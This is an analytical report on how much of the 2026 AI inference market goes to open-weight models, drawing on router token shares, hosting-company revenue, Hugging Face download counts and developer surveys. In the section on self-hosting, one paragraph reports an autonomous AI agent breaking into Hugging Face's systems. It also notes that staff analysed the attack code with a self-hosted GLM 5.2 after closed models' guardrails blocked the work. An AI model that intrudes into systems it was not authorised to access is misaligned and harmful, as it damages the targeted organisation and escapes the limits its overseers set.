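Up to July, most of this gain came from Google's share. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40% in April, during what Vercel describes as a surge, to 10.7% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. The change was largest in consumer products, where Google's share of personal-assistant tokens fell by more than half in July and DeepSeek's more than tripled. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 42% of tokens in June and 43% in July, so the labs whose revenue forecasters extrapolate lost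 almost no share to open-weight models that month. Their combined share must have fallen by September, because open-weight models then had over 70% of tokens, which left less than 30% for all closed models.

Closed models were also growing in absolute terms. Total tokens on the gateway rose 20% in May, according to Vercel's June report, *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume* (2026), then another 29% in June and 59% in July. Combined with the token shares, these figures imply that the four open-weight labs' tokens grew about eightfold between April and July, while everyone else's grew by roughly 77%. Spending on everyone else's models more than doubled. Some of that growth comes from customers joining the gateway, but a lab can lose token share on a router while selling much more than before.

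### What 56% of tokens and 14% of spending imply about price

Suppose Vercel's customers used 100 million tokens in August and spent $100 on them. (The real totals are far larger, but they cancel out.) Open-weight models processed 56 million of those tokens for $14, or 25 cents per million. Closed models processed the other 44 million for $86, or about $1.95 per million. The average closed token therefore cost about 7.8 times as much as the average open-weight one. In general, if t is the open-weight token share and s the open-weight spend share, then

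closed price / open price = t(1 − s) / (s(1 − t))

Vaughan-Nichols did the same calculation and also got 7.8, so the average open-weight price was about one-eighth of the closed price.

The ratio compares everything people buy from the open-weight labs with everything they buy from the others. The mix of models differs between the two, so a customer who switches from a closed model to an equally good open one will not necessarily save seven-eighths. In July, V4 Flash, DeepSeek's cheapest model, cost a sixteenth of the gateway's average price per token and processed nearly a fifth of all tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, a cheap closed model, cost a sixth of the average, only 2.7 times as much as V4 Flash.

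Two expensive open-weight models built for long agent tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, brought in more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. That is at least 69% of the gateway's average price, about the level of Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. So part of the eightfold gap comes from people using open-weight models for cheap, high-volume work and Claude for expensive work, rather than from lower prices for the same work.

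The ratio also varies a lot from month to month as the baskets change. It fell from about 10 in June to 6 in July, when K3 and GLM 5.2 accounted for the entire increase in open-weight spending. Estimates of lost closed-model revenue based on open-weight tokens would therefore differ considerably depending on the month used. They would also depend on whether the buyers would have paid closed-model prices at all.

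Vercel calculates "spend" by valuing every request at the lab's published list price, not at what the customer actually paid. It does this to measure all customers the same way, because some bring their own API keys, the codes that identify an account with a lab. These customers send requests through Vercel but pay the lab directly, at a price Vercel may not know.

This probably makes the open-weight spend share a little too low. Large customers of the closed labs negotiate discounts, as Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter show. If customers paid on average 20% less than list price for closed models and full price for open-weight ones, the open-weight spend share in August would have been 17% instead of 14%, and the price ratio 6.3 instead of 7.8. The 20% is illustrative, but the discount would have to be implausibly large to bring the spend share near the token share.

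### Databricks

Databricks sells software that companies use to store and analyse their data, and its Unity Gateway connects them to AI models. Databricks' *Unity AI Gateway generally available* says that over a quadrillion tokens went through the gateway in a year, an average of about 19 trillion a week. That is probably more than Vercel's gateway handles, but a small fraction of OpenRouter's traffic in November. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) says the data covers more than 10,000 organisations. These are large corporate customers, which the other two datasets may lack.

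*Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% at the start of November. Databricks explains in its notes on the index that these shares cover only models it hosts, so Blake's description of them as shares of all enterprise token traffic is too broad. Tokens that companies send through Unity Gateway to models on other providers' servers count in the index's other charts but not in this one.

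Databricks sorts tokens by model instead of by provider. It counts GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma as open-weight and everything else as closed. This definition is wider than Vercel's, yet Databricks' open-weight share in July was only a fifth of Vercel's. Their customers' use of open-weight models must therefore differ even more than the published shares do.

Databricks' customers also seem to buy more expensive closed models. Anthropic had 61.5% of closed-model tokens and 70.1% of closed-model spending in early November, so its average token cost about 1.5 times as much as the average token from other closed labs. On Vercel's gateway in July, Anthropic's average token cost nearly three times as much as the average from other labs. The comparison is rough because the months differ and Vercel's narrow definition of open-weight leaves some open-weight models among the non-Anthropic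 models. One likely reason for the difference is that Vercel's customers run a lot of consumer products on models like GPT-5-Nano, while Databricks' customers mostly want stronger models for their own staff, which would make them slower to adopt a cheap open-weight model.

Then their use of open-weight models quadrupled in less than four months. Better models are one explanation, since GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 had both come out by mid-July. Databricks may have contributed too. In August it introduced Smart Routing, which automatically picks a model for each coding task, and in November it published an article arguing for enterprise use of open-weight models on its platform. If software chooses the model, the share can change quickly without each company deciding to switch. That would still be real use of open-weight models, but it would make the rise at Databricks a poor guide to companies that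 choose models themselves.

### Why the shares differ, and which way the errors run

Router figures overstate the open-weight share of the market because companies choose whether to use a router, and those that do are the most likely to switch models. This is probably the largest error in the OpenRouter and Vercel figures. On Vercel's gateway, switching models means changing one line of code. Among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix and three in five changed at least a quarter. The typical employee with a company ChatGPT account has never switched providers for a slightly lower price. Vaughan-Nichols quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, as saying in August that "enterprise adoption is still early".

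Heavy users of closed models often have good reason to buy directly from the lab, where they can negotiate a discount or get subscriptions that cover a lot of use for a fixed fee. By one estimate, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. If a company uses a billion tokens of Claude a month through subscriptions, which routers don't record, and 200 million tokens of DeepSeek a month through OpenRouter to sort its email, it appears in OpenRouter's data as a customer that uses only open-weight models. In fact, they account for 17% of its tokens. This also raises the open-weight share in the router figures, perhaps by a lot.

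Vercel's token count partly corrects for this by including some usage bought directly from the labs, which customers route through the gateway with their own keys. Databricks' split between open and closed models leaves out requests to outside providers. Most of those requests probably go to closed models, so leaving them out raises the open-weight share. If outside traffic were as large as hosted traffic and 95% closed, the November share would fall from 31% to 18%. Nobody outside Databricks knows the real proportions, so the 31% is best read as an upper estimate for traffic on its gateway.

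Free models inflate the open-weight share on OpenRouter. OpenRouter ranks the free version of a model separately from the paid one, and two free versions, MiniMax M3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, made the top ten in September. Together they had 11% of the top ten's tokens. Excluding them lowers the open-weight share by only two to five points, depending on how one classifies Hy4 preview. Whether to exclude them depends on the question. Free answers can be useful, and revenue doesn't count them, but people also use free models for things they wouldn't pay for.

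OpenRouter also removes requests that users or apps keep private. Companies with confidential data seem more likely than hobbyists to keep requests private, and they seem to prefer closed models, so the exclusion probably raises the open-weight share. It could instead lower the share if many of the private users chose open-weight models because they care about privacy.

A different problem is that agents make tokens a bad measure of work. A language model doesn't retain the previous steps of a task, so an agent usually resends the whole history at every step. Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 2,000 tokens at each step, and takes 20 steps. The history at the last step is 48,000 tokens long, but the router has counted 580,000 input tokens over the whole task.

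Vercel's June report found that just under a quarter of requests ended with the model calling a tool, as agents do, but these requests carried well over half of the tokens. On average, they used more than three times as many tokens as other requests. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as the earlier K2.5. A lab that replaces a chat model with an agent model can therefore gain a lot of token share without handling any more requests. Low prices probably increase token use further, since users of a cheap model have less reason to keep the history short. If so, the open-weight token share overstates the open-weight share of finished tasks.

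However, Claude and GPT agents also resend their histories, and much of their use goes through subscriptions that router data leaves out. Including that use would lower the open-weight share of tokens across the market. Agents therefore bias the router figures upward both because token counts include resent text and because they omit subscription use.

Smaller differences between models can also skew token shares in either direction. OpenRouter points out that some models write longer answers than others, and that models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If an open-weight model needs 1,300 tokens for an answer that a closed one gives in 1,000, and each model answers half the requests, the open-weight model would account for 57% of the tokens written.

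Most of these errors would distort estimates of the open-weight share's growth less than estimates of its level if they stayed constant. If the share on a router were always twice the market's, a rise from 10% to 20% on the router would still mean that the market's share had doubled. But the routers' customers are changing quickly. OpenRouter's traffic grew 29-fold in a year, and some of the new customers may have come for the open-weight models. When a company that already used DeepSeek elsewhere moves to a router, the router's open-weight share rises while the market's stays the same.

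Vercel's data suggest that the change has been uneven across customers. Kitson reports that, among teams using over 10 million tokens in each month, the median team paid 7.6% less per token in August than in July. The average price across the whole gateway fell by 23.2%. New customers or a few very large ones must explain much of the difference. In June, open-weight models already had 29% of tokens, but only about one in eight enterprise customers ran one in production, even though Vercel used a broader definition of open-weight models for the customer figure. A few large customers could reverse these changes just as quickly.

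Fewer errors make the router figures too low. One is Vercel's narrow definition. The more important one is that heavy users of open-weight models can also bypass routers, by renting a model from a hosting company under contract or running it on their own machines. At the prices on Vercel's gateway, this saves little on a few million tokens, but a company that processes trillions might save a great deal. Even so, Tunguz described open models as only "a fraction of overall inference" in the same post that gave them 69% of OpenRouter's leading traffic. This seems right for the market in June, and only a very large amount of hidden open-weight use would make it wrong.

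## Open-weight models sold by hosting companies

Companies that contract directly with a host instead of using a router pay either by the token or for each GPU the host keeps ready, according to *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

In November 2026 Lambert tried to measure this market using disclosures by three hosting start-ups, Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten. Fireworks had just announced that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customised for its customers. OpenRouter was handling about 30 trillion a day that month across open and closed models.

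Hardly any of Fireworks' traffic passes through OpenRouter. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for 220 billion, or 45%, of the tokens Fireworks served to OpenRouter's users, which implies a total of about 490 billion. Even if Fireworks had served all of these in one day, they would be only about 1% of its daily volume. A business that has fine-tuned a model on its own data is unlikely to offer it on a public router, so most use of such models would not appear there.

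### What the hosts disclose

All three hosts are private companies that release figures mainly when raising money, and they presumably choose flattering ones. Fireworks' *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* claimed an annual revenue run rate above $1 billion and more than 40 trillion tokens a day in July. If the true numbers were close to those thresholds, Fireworks was earning about 7 cents per million tokens. Open-weight tokens on Vercel's gateway cost an average of 25 cents per million in August.

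Seven cents is low but believable, because hosts can store their processing of the history that agents resend and charge much less for this cached input. Vantage estimates that 94% of the input to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Fireworks came from the cache. Buyers therefore paid about 4 cents per million tokens on average, although the list price was 45 cents for input and $1.80 for output.

In its July press release, Fireworks (2026) said its run rate had grown fivefold in a year while its daily tokens rose from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion. So its revenue per token must have nearly doubled. Customers may have moved to larger models, or Fireworks may have sold more of its other services. Besides charging by the token, it sells dedicated and reserved GPU capacity, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026). Fireworks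 had published no newer revenue figure by late October, even though it was reportedly asking investors for twice its July valuation.

The November announcement seems inconsistent with the July one. In July, Fireworks said that customised models produced more than 95% of its tokens, which is at least 38 trillion a day. According to Lambert, the company said this part of its business had more than doubled since the summer. That implies at least 76 trillion a day by November, but Fireworks announced "more than 40 trillion". It may have repeated an old number or narrowed its definition of a customised model.

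Lambert calls the 40 trillion "just one slice" of Fireworks' inference and expects the total to be well above 100 trillion a day. But if customised models still make up 95% of the traffic, the total is about 42 trillion, or about 80 trillion if the doubling is right. Forty trillion is therefore the safer number to use.

Together AI's *Announcing our Series C* describes the company as one of the world's largest producers of AI tokens. PYMNTS's *Together AI Raises $800 Million to Scale Cheaper Open-Source Models* reports that the company's annual bookings passed $1.15 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Bookings count the value of contracts when they are signed, before the revenue is earned. A customer who signs up in June for $12 million of service over the next year adds $12 million to bookings at once but only $1 million a month to revenue. The research firm Sacra estimates that Together's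 revenue was running at about $1 billion a year in February 2026, up from $618 million at the end of 2025 (*Together AI*). Some of that revenue comes from customers training models on Together's machines rather than from inference.

Sacra's *Baseten* estimates that Baseten was earning $600 million a year in March, three times as much as in December. Baseten's *Announcing our Series F* claims that revenue grew 20-fold in a year and inference volume 40-fold, which means revenue per unit of volume halved. Baseten handles more than a billion calls a day, according to Converge Digest's *Baseten Raises $1.5 Billion to Expand AI Inference Infrastructure*. That doesn't show how many tokens it processes, because a call can be a one-line question or a step in a long coding task. At 1,000 tokens per call, Baseten would be processing about a trillion tokens a day. At 20,000, it would be processing about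 20 trillion, half as much as Fireworks claimed in July.

The latest revenue figures for the three hosts, dated between February and July, total about $2.6 billion a year. That is 2.5% of the $105 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August.

The hosts' revenue was growing at least as fast as the labs'. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts Fireworks' revenue at about $305 million at the end of 2025 and $800 million in May, a 2.6-fold increase. By about the same time, according to Evans (2026), Anthropic had passed $47 billion and OpenAI had apparently passed $30 billion. The two labs' combined revenue had also grown about 2.6-fold since the start of the year. Baseten's revenue tripled in the first quarter, while the two labs' revenue nearly doubled, according to You and Bye's figures. However, open-weight models made their largest gains on Vercel's gateway in the late summer, and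 there are no later revenue figures for the hosts to compare.

### Large clouds and model developers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell access to open-weight models, and together they could easily sell more than the three start-ups. None of them gives a usable breakdown. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business served more tokens in the first quarter of 2026 than in its entire previous history, but that comparison doesn't include the number of tokens or separate open-weight models from Claude.

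Google publishes volumes for its whole platform and for its API, but neither separates open-weight models from its closed Gemini models. Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May, according to PitchBook's *Machine Economy Rising* (2026). OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, each handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute through their APIs, or about 22 trillion a day. Fireworks claimed nearly twice that in July. OpenAI's API volume may be well above 15 billion a minute, and that figure excludes ChatGPT, but its total revenue was about 40 times Fireworks'. A host can therefore be among the larger processors of tokens and have comparatively little revenue.

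Fireworks' website lists Microsoft as a customer. If Microsoft resells any of what it buys from Fireworks, adding the two companies' open-weight sales would count the same money twice.

More is known about Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, because its shares trade in Hong Kong. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, or about $142 million, nearly five times as much as a year earlier. About $123 million of that came from its API and developer platform, or about $246 million at an annual rate.

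That rate is probably out of date. Mo and Baptista, in *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, cite a J.P. Morgan note in which analysts expect revenue of 5 billion yuan in 2026. (Zhipu is Z.ai's older name.) Z.ai would have to take in about 4 billion yuan in the second half to reach that total, or $1.2 billion at an annual rate. If the forecast is right, You and Bye's statement that every smaller developer earns less than $1 billion could soon be false.

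For DeepSeek and Moonshot, that statement is almost the only information available, and some of the reports behind it may date from late 2025. Alibaba is not in the comparison because it is mainly a retail and cloud company, and its revenue from serving Qwen is unknown.

### Where the money from a finished product goes

Cursor, which built an internal model on Qwen, is the best example of a commercial product that uses an open-weight model. Fireworks advertises an account of how Cursor trained its Composer coding model on the Fireworks platform.

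The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* uses Cursor to show where a customer's money goes when the model is closed. Of every $100 the customer pays, Cursor passes about $60 to Anthropic or OpenAI, and the lab passes about $30 of that to a cloud company. Suppose Cursor instead paid a host $20 to run Cursor's own model, and the host spent $12 of that on GPUs (both numbers are invented). The money would then appear in the following places.

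| Who books the money | Closed model inside | Open-weight model inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | $100 | $100 |
| Frontier lab | $60 | $0 |
| Hosting company | – | $20 |
| Owner of the GPUs | $30 | $12 |
| Sum of everyone's revenue | $190 | $132 |
| What the customer paid | $100 | $100 |

The customer pays the same and may not notice any difference, but the frontier lab's revenue falls from $60 to zero. If competition then forces Cursor to pass on its $40 saving, the customer pays $60, and even a complete count of market spending will show a 40% drop for the same work.

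Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, is a less clear case. In June 2026 Fireworks published an article claiming that it and Harvey had beaten closed models on cost and quality by combining open-source models "with frontier advisors". If the advisors are closed models, as the phrase suggests, Harvey uses a law firm's subscription to pay a host for some of the work and a frontier lab for the rest, while the firm sees only a single bill from Harvey. The claim about quality is marketing, so the article is better evidence that such combinations exist than that they work well.

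Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, doubts that ordinary companies are switching mostly to open models. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, he says the companies that have done so are businesses like Shopify, Airbnb and Coinbase, not CVS, UnitedHealth or Hertz. Fireworks' published customers, which include Uber, Shopify and DoorDash, fit that description. But ordinary companies can still buy Harvey or Cursor, and through those products they may use open-weight models much more than they choose them directly.

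### Comparing the hosts with the whole market

Exponential View estimates generative AI revenue outside China at $110 billion for the year to June 2026, or $175 billion a year at June's rate. This is probably the most careful estimate of the whole market.

Its researchers measure what each company adds, to avoid counting the same dollar at every layer, as the $190 column above does. They first estimate the revenue of about a thousand companies. For the largest, they build financial models to work out how much of that revenue goes to suppliers also on the list, and subtract those payments. A Cursor customer's $100 then counts as $40 for Cursor, $30 for the lab and $30 for the cloud company, which adds up to what the customer paid.

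Azhar says that cloud providers don't break out their AI businesses "consistently at all", so many of these payments are estimates. The team checks the result against chip purchases, power capacity and later leaks, and gives each input a confidence rating. Differences in definition can matter even more than estimation errors. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach found that three widely cited totals for business AI revenue in 2025 differed by a factor of 40, although none was wrong by its own definition.

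Exponential View also estimates that the world used more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2026, 14 times as many as a year earlier, according to The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026). Fireworks' 40 trillion tokens a day is 1.2 quadrillion a month, or about 4% of that total. OpenRouter's 210 trillion a week is about 0.9 quadrillion a month, or about 3%.

The 4% for Fireworks is a reasonable comparison because the company had already claimed 40 trillion tokens a day in July. The 3% for OpenRouter is less sound because it divides a November volume by a summer total. If world volume kept growing 14-fold a year, it tripled in the five months to November, and OpenRouter's share that month was about 1%. The two percentages also can't be added to get an open-weight share, because much of OpenRouter's traffic goes to closed models and some of its open-weight traffic runs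 on Fireworks.

Companies probably also count tokens differently, and may disagree on whether to include cached input, hidden reasoning and text that their own products process in the background. The world total also seems to cover much more than paid use. The Business Engineer gives an average API price of about $2 per million tokens. At that price, 30 quadrillion tokens a month would cost $720 billion a year, four times Exponential View's revenue estimate. Free use, subscriptions and discounts for cached input must account for much of the difference, along with Chinese use if the token total includes it.

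### Why the rest of the $175 billion is not open-weight spending

Around the time of Exponential View's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $77 billion. Subtracting that from the estimate leaves $98 billion, which is neither an upper limit on spending on open-weight models nor a rough measure of it.

Most of the gap probably comes from sources other than open-weight models. In the Cursor example, the lab books $60 of the customer's $100, so a market of only such customers would have a 40% gap even if no one used open-weight models. The gap also includes Google's sales of Gemini, sales by companies such as ElevenLabs that make their own voice models, and the part of OpenAI's cloud sales that OpenAI doesn't book as revenue.

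Azhar says the estimate also includes what labs pay cloud companies for the computing power to train their models. Labs can pay for training with investors' money, so some of the $175 billion isn't spending by AI's users. This would help explain why data centres get so much of the total. DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows* reports that of $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $22.5 billion went to data-centre operators, $5 billion to model developers and $2.5 billion to application companies. Data centres got 75% of the money, compared with 30% in the Cursor example.

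The gap is not an upper limit, because the $98 billion estimate excludes China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai presumably make a large part of their sales.

### A range for paid open-weight inference

A better approach is to add up the sellers' revenue. The table gives low, middle and high estimates of what customers were paying for open-weight inference in the summer of 2026, in billions of dollars a year. The estimates include China but exclude the mark-up on products such as Cursor and what companies spend on renting GPUs to run models themselves.

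| Seller | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Open-weight developers' own services | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Large clouds and all other hosts | 1.0 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 7.0 | 17.7 |

The low estimate assumes that half of the three start-ups' $2.6 billion came from training, plain GPU rental and models that are not open-weight. The middle estimate counts the full $2.6 billion. The high estimate also assumes that Baseten's revenue doubled again after March and that all of Together's bookings had turned into revenue.

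The low estimate for the developers uses Z.ai's API sales in the first half of the year and assumes less than $500 million for everyone else. The high estimate uses the $1.2 billion rate that analysts' forecasts imply for Z.ai's second half and assumes just under $1 billion each for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The middle estimate is a guess between the two.

The bottom row, which covers the large clouds and smaller hosts, including Alibaba's cloud, is a guess in all three cases. Their combined revenue is set somewhat below that of the three start-ups in the low case, equal to it in the middle case and three times as high in the high case. This guessed revenue makes up more than half of the high total, so a single disclosure from Amazon or Microsoft could narrow the range more than any further work on the start-ups.

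The range is 3% to 17% of the $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in August, with a middle value of 7%. The high end would make open-weight models about 14% of the combined spending, the same as their share on Vercel's gateway in August. That looks unlikely, because Vercel's customers probably favour open-weight models more than most buyers do.

Token volumes also suggest that the high estimate of $17.7 billion is too high. At Fireworks' average price of 7 cents per million tokens, that amount would buy about 70% of all the tokens in the world, which can't be right when Google alone had about a tenth and ChatGPT is so widely used. The high estimate is plausible only if most open-weight tokens cost several times more than Fireworks' do. At the middle estimate of $7 billion and prices of 7 to 25 cents per million, hosting companies would be selling 2.3 to 8.5 quadrillion open-weight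 tokens a month, or 8% to 28% of the world total.

Paid open-weight use has probably grown faster than the labs' revenue since then. If it doubled between the summer and November, as Fireworks reportedly says its customised-model business did, the middle estimate would now be $14 billion, or 11% of the two labs' latest combined run rate of $131 billion. But Fireworks' claim covers only part of its business and is hard to reconcile with what the company said in July.

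## Self-hosted use in downloads, surveys and hardware

Routers and hosting companies count tokens because they bill for them. When a company runs GLM 5.2 on its own servers, nobody bills for the tokens, so nobody outside the company learns how many the model processed. The serving software may keep a log, but it stays on the company's machines.

An autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM 5.2 on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). No frontier lab or host earned anything from this use of GLM 5.2, and outsiders know about it only because Hugging Face wrote about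 it.

Estimates of self-hosting have to rely on indirect evidence, such as downloads of model weights, developer surveys, the number of servers visible from the internet, and the number of chips that could be running the models.

### What counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face is stored as a repository of files, and a large model can have dozens of weight files. To avoid counting each one, Hugging Face counts requests for a single file, by default a small settings file called config.json. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for that file counts as a download, including HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without its contents. A program that only checks whether its saved copy is up to date can therefore add a download without fetching any weights.

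The rule is different for GGUF, a file format common in programs that run models on personal computers. GGUF repositories typically offer the same model at several levels of compression, and most people fetch only one file, so Hugging Face counts every GGUF file as a download. Someone who copies a repository with 20 versions adds 20 downloads. The count can also be too low. A program that fetches the weights but skips the settings file may add nothing, as a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero* explains.

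Suppose a company runs an automated software test 500 times a day, and each test starts on a clean machine that has to download a small model again. The tests add 15,000 downloads a month, even if they only check that the model loads. Suppose another company downloads GLM 5.2 once and copies it to servers with 100 GPUs. If each GPU processes 1,000 tokens a second, the company processes 8.6 billion tokens a day but adds only one download.

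Hosting companies and clouds can keep their own copies of the weights, so download counts don't separate self-hosting from paid hosting. The counts also leave out people who get models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

Download totals are a poor guide to use of the kind of AI that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, because they include models that cannot write text. The most downloaded model of 2026, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small model from several years ago that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that search software can compare them. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. Alibaba's Qwen models, the most popular open-weight family, had about 2 billion in total.

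Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among repositories that state a size, and those above 100 billion account for about 1%. On the routers, though, much of the open-weight traffic goes to very large models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's downloads at about 55 times Moonshot's, but that doesn't mean Qwen does 55 times as much work. Part of the download gap between small and large models exists because developers release many more small ones. When Hugging Face (2026) compared only the ten most popular models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion.

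*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up these counts more thoroughly than any other work. It used internal logs from Hugging Face, where some of the researchers work, from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted each user at most once a day for each model and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

For much of their analysis, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automated systems keep requesting old models after people have stopped using them. For instance, the automatic tests for vLLM, a popular program for serving models, downloaded a small model called OPT-125M. The age limit removes many requests like these, but it also removes downloads by companies that are still running a model from two years ago.

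Even the cleaned download counts do not measure use. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* states that it does not claim downloads measure deployment, API calls or revenue. It treats downloads as a sign of how much attention and reuse one model gets compared with another.

The download data contain good evidence that many people run models on personal computers. LM Studio is an application for running models this way, and an account called lmstudio-community repackages other developers' models for it. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, this account had 16.4% of downloads, more than DeepSeek's own account (9.6%) and Qwen's (4.6%) combined. A similar account that prepares models for Apple computers had another 2.6%. People who download files in these formats almost certainly intend to run them locally, so at least 19% of the downloads of new models were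 probably for local use. Some of those people will have used the models only briefly.

The number of repositories labelled as GGUF grew 464% in the first seven months of 2026, while the number labelled for Transformers, a software library more common among researchers, grew 16%. This suggests that local use of models has grown, but repository counts don't measure use. Of all models on Hugging Face, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, so much of the growth could consist of copies that hardly anyone has downloaded.

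Repackaging also makes it hard to measure how popular a developer's models are. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face hosts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen published only 54. Downloads of the other 28,477 count toward other accounts unless a researcher traces each copy back to its original.

### From Llama to Qwen

Downloads are more useful for comparing similar models than for measuring total use. The biggest change they show is that Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the usual choice for running or adapting an open-weight model.

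*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models, leaving out search models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2. In its data, Qwen's all-time downloads passed Llama's in September 2025 and were nearly twice as high by March 2026. In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than double the combined total of eight other leading developers.

Hugging Face's August 2026 figures show a much wider gap between Qwen and Meta. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, gives about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen that year and 227 million for Meta.

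| Count | Qwen | Llama or Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, all-time to September 2025 | 325.4 million | 323.7 million |
| Lambert and Brand, all-time to March 2026 | 942.1 million | 476.0 million |
| Hugging Face, 2026 up to the August report | about 2,045 million | about 227 million (all Meta models) |

Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of its AI models. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes this as the total for the past six months, while CCPIT describes it as the cumulative total across all platforms. The cumulative reading is easier to reconcile with Hugging Face's number.

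Other counts differ even more. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 during 2025, which is more than Lambert and Brand count for all Llama models since their release. The two teams filter the data differently and may assign repackaged copies differently, so their totals are not comparable.

Lambert and Brand also removed suspicious spikes from their data up to July 2025, but added unfiltered counts from August. This change probably exaggerates growth after that date, including the sixfold rise in all-time downloads between March 2025 and March 2026. It also came just before Qwen overtook Llama, so the exact month when that happened is doubtful.

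A separate measure confirms the direction of the change. Developers who adapt a model and publish the result usually name the model they started from. Qwen's share of these new adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Adapting a model takes more effort than requesting a settings file, so it is better evidence of interest in the model.

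Lambert and Brand argue that, despite these flaws, downloads correlate strongly with all the available data on use. The correlation holds much better for countries than for individual companies. Chinese models' downloads rose, and so did their share of the tokens that OpenRouter's top open models handled, from 2.8% to over 70%. But DeepSeek, which had up to 75.6% of those tokens in June 2025, did not pass the French developer Mistral in all-time downloads until January 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27.2% of the tokens within about a month of its release, with no comparable rise in downloads. Llama dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten while its downloads kept growing.

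One explanation is that people use OpenRouter for models too big to run themselves and download the ones that fit on their own machines. If so, router data does not show which models self-hosters use, and the most downloaded models are not necessarily the most used.

The switch from Llama to Qwen has little direct effect on a revenue-based forecast, but it can mislead anyone who treats Llama as representative of open-weight models. Menlo Ventures' survey found open models losing ground in American companies in 2025, partly because Llama had stagnated. Downloads of open models rose steeply that same year.

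### What developers report

In the survey by Mozilla and SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones. The sample was 1,494 people around the world who were adding AI features to their applications in May 2026, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*. Most programmers who only use a coding assistant would not qualify, and neither would the office workers who make up much of ChatGPT's audience. Both groups probably use closed models more than the respondents do.

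Closed models also move ahead of open ones in production use. Of the developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Multiplying each rate by the share of developers using that type of model gives 40% of the whole sample running an open model in production and 45% running a closed one.

Company size makes much more difference to the production use of closed models than of open ones. Among professional developers who used closed models, the proportion running them in production rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in companies with more than 1,000 employees. Among those who used open models, it rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would put open models into production more often too. This seems right but incomplete, because large companies may also prefer closed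 models for the contract and security certificates that come with them. Large companies probably run more tokens per application, so this preference would make the open-weight share of use lower than the open-weight share of developers.

The survey does not distinguish developers who pay Fireworks to run DeepSeek from those who run it on their own server. According to Mozilla, 23% of developers named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling as a challenge with open models, about as many as named maintenance. A hosting company takes care of most of these problems, so many of the developers who named them have presumably tried to run a model themselves. But some may have given up afterwards. Developers who had stopped using open models mentioned operational problems more often than those who had stayed, while the two groups mentioned cost and compliance about equally often.

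In 2025, 63% of respondents to a survey for McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* worked for organisations that used an open-source AI model.

A given share of users can correspond to almost any share of use. Suppose that, of 100 developers, 79 use open models and 71 use closed ones. If each open-model user processes 1 million open-weight tokens a month and each closed-model user processes 20 million closed tokens, open models have 5% of the tokens. If the amounts are swapped, they have 96%. Mozilla comes closest to measuring intensity when it reports that developers used open models for 5.1 purposes on average and closed ones for 4.6. However, one test message and a customer-service system that runs all year each count as one purpose.

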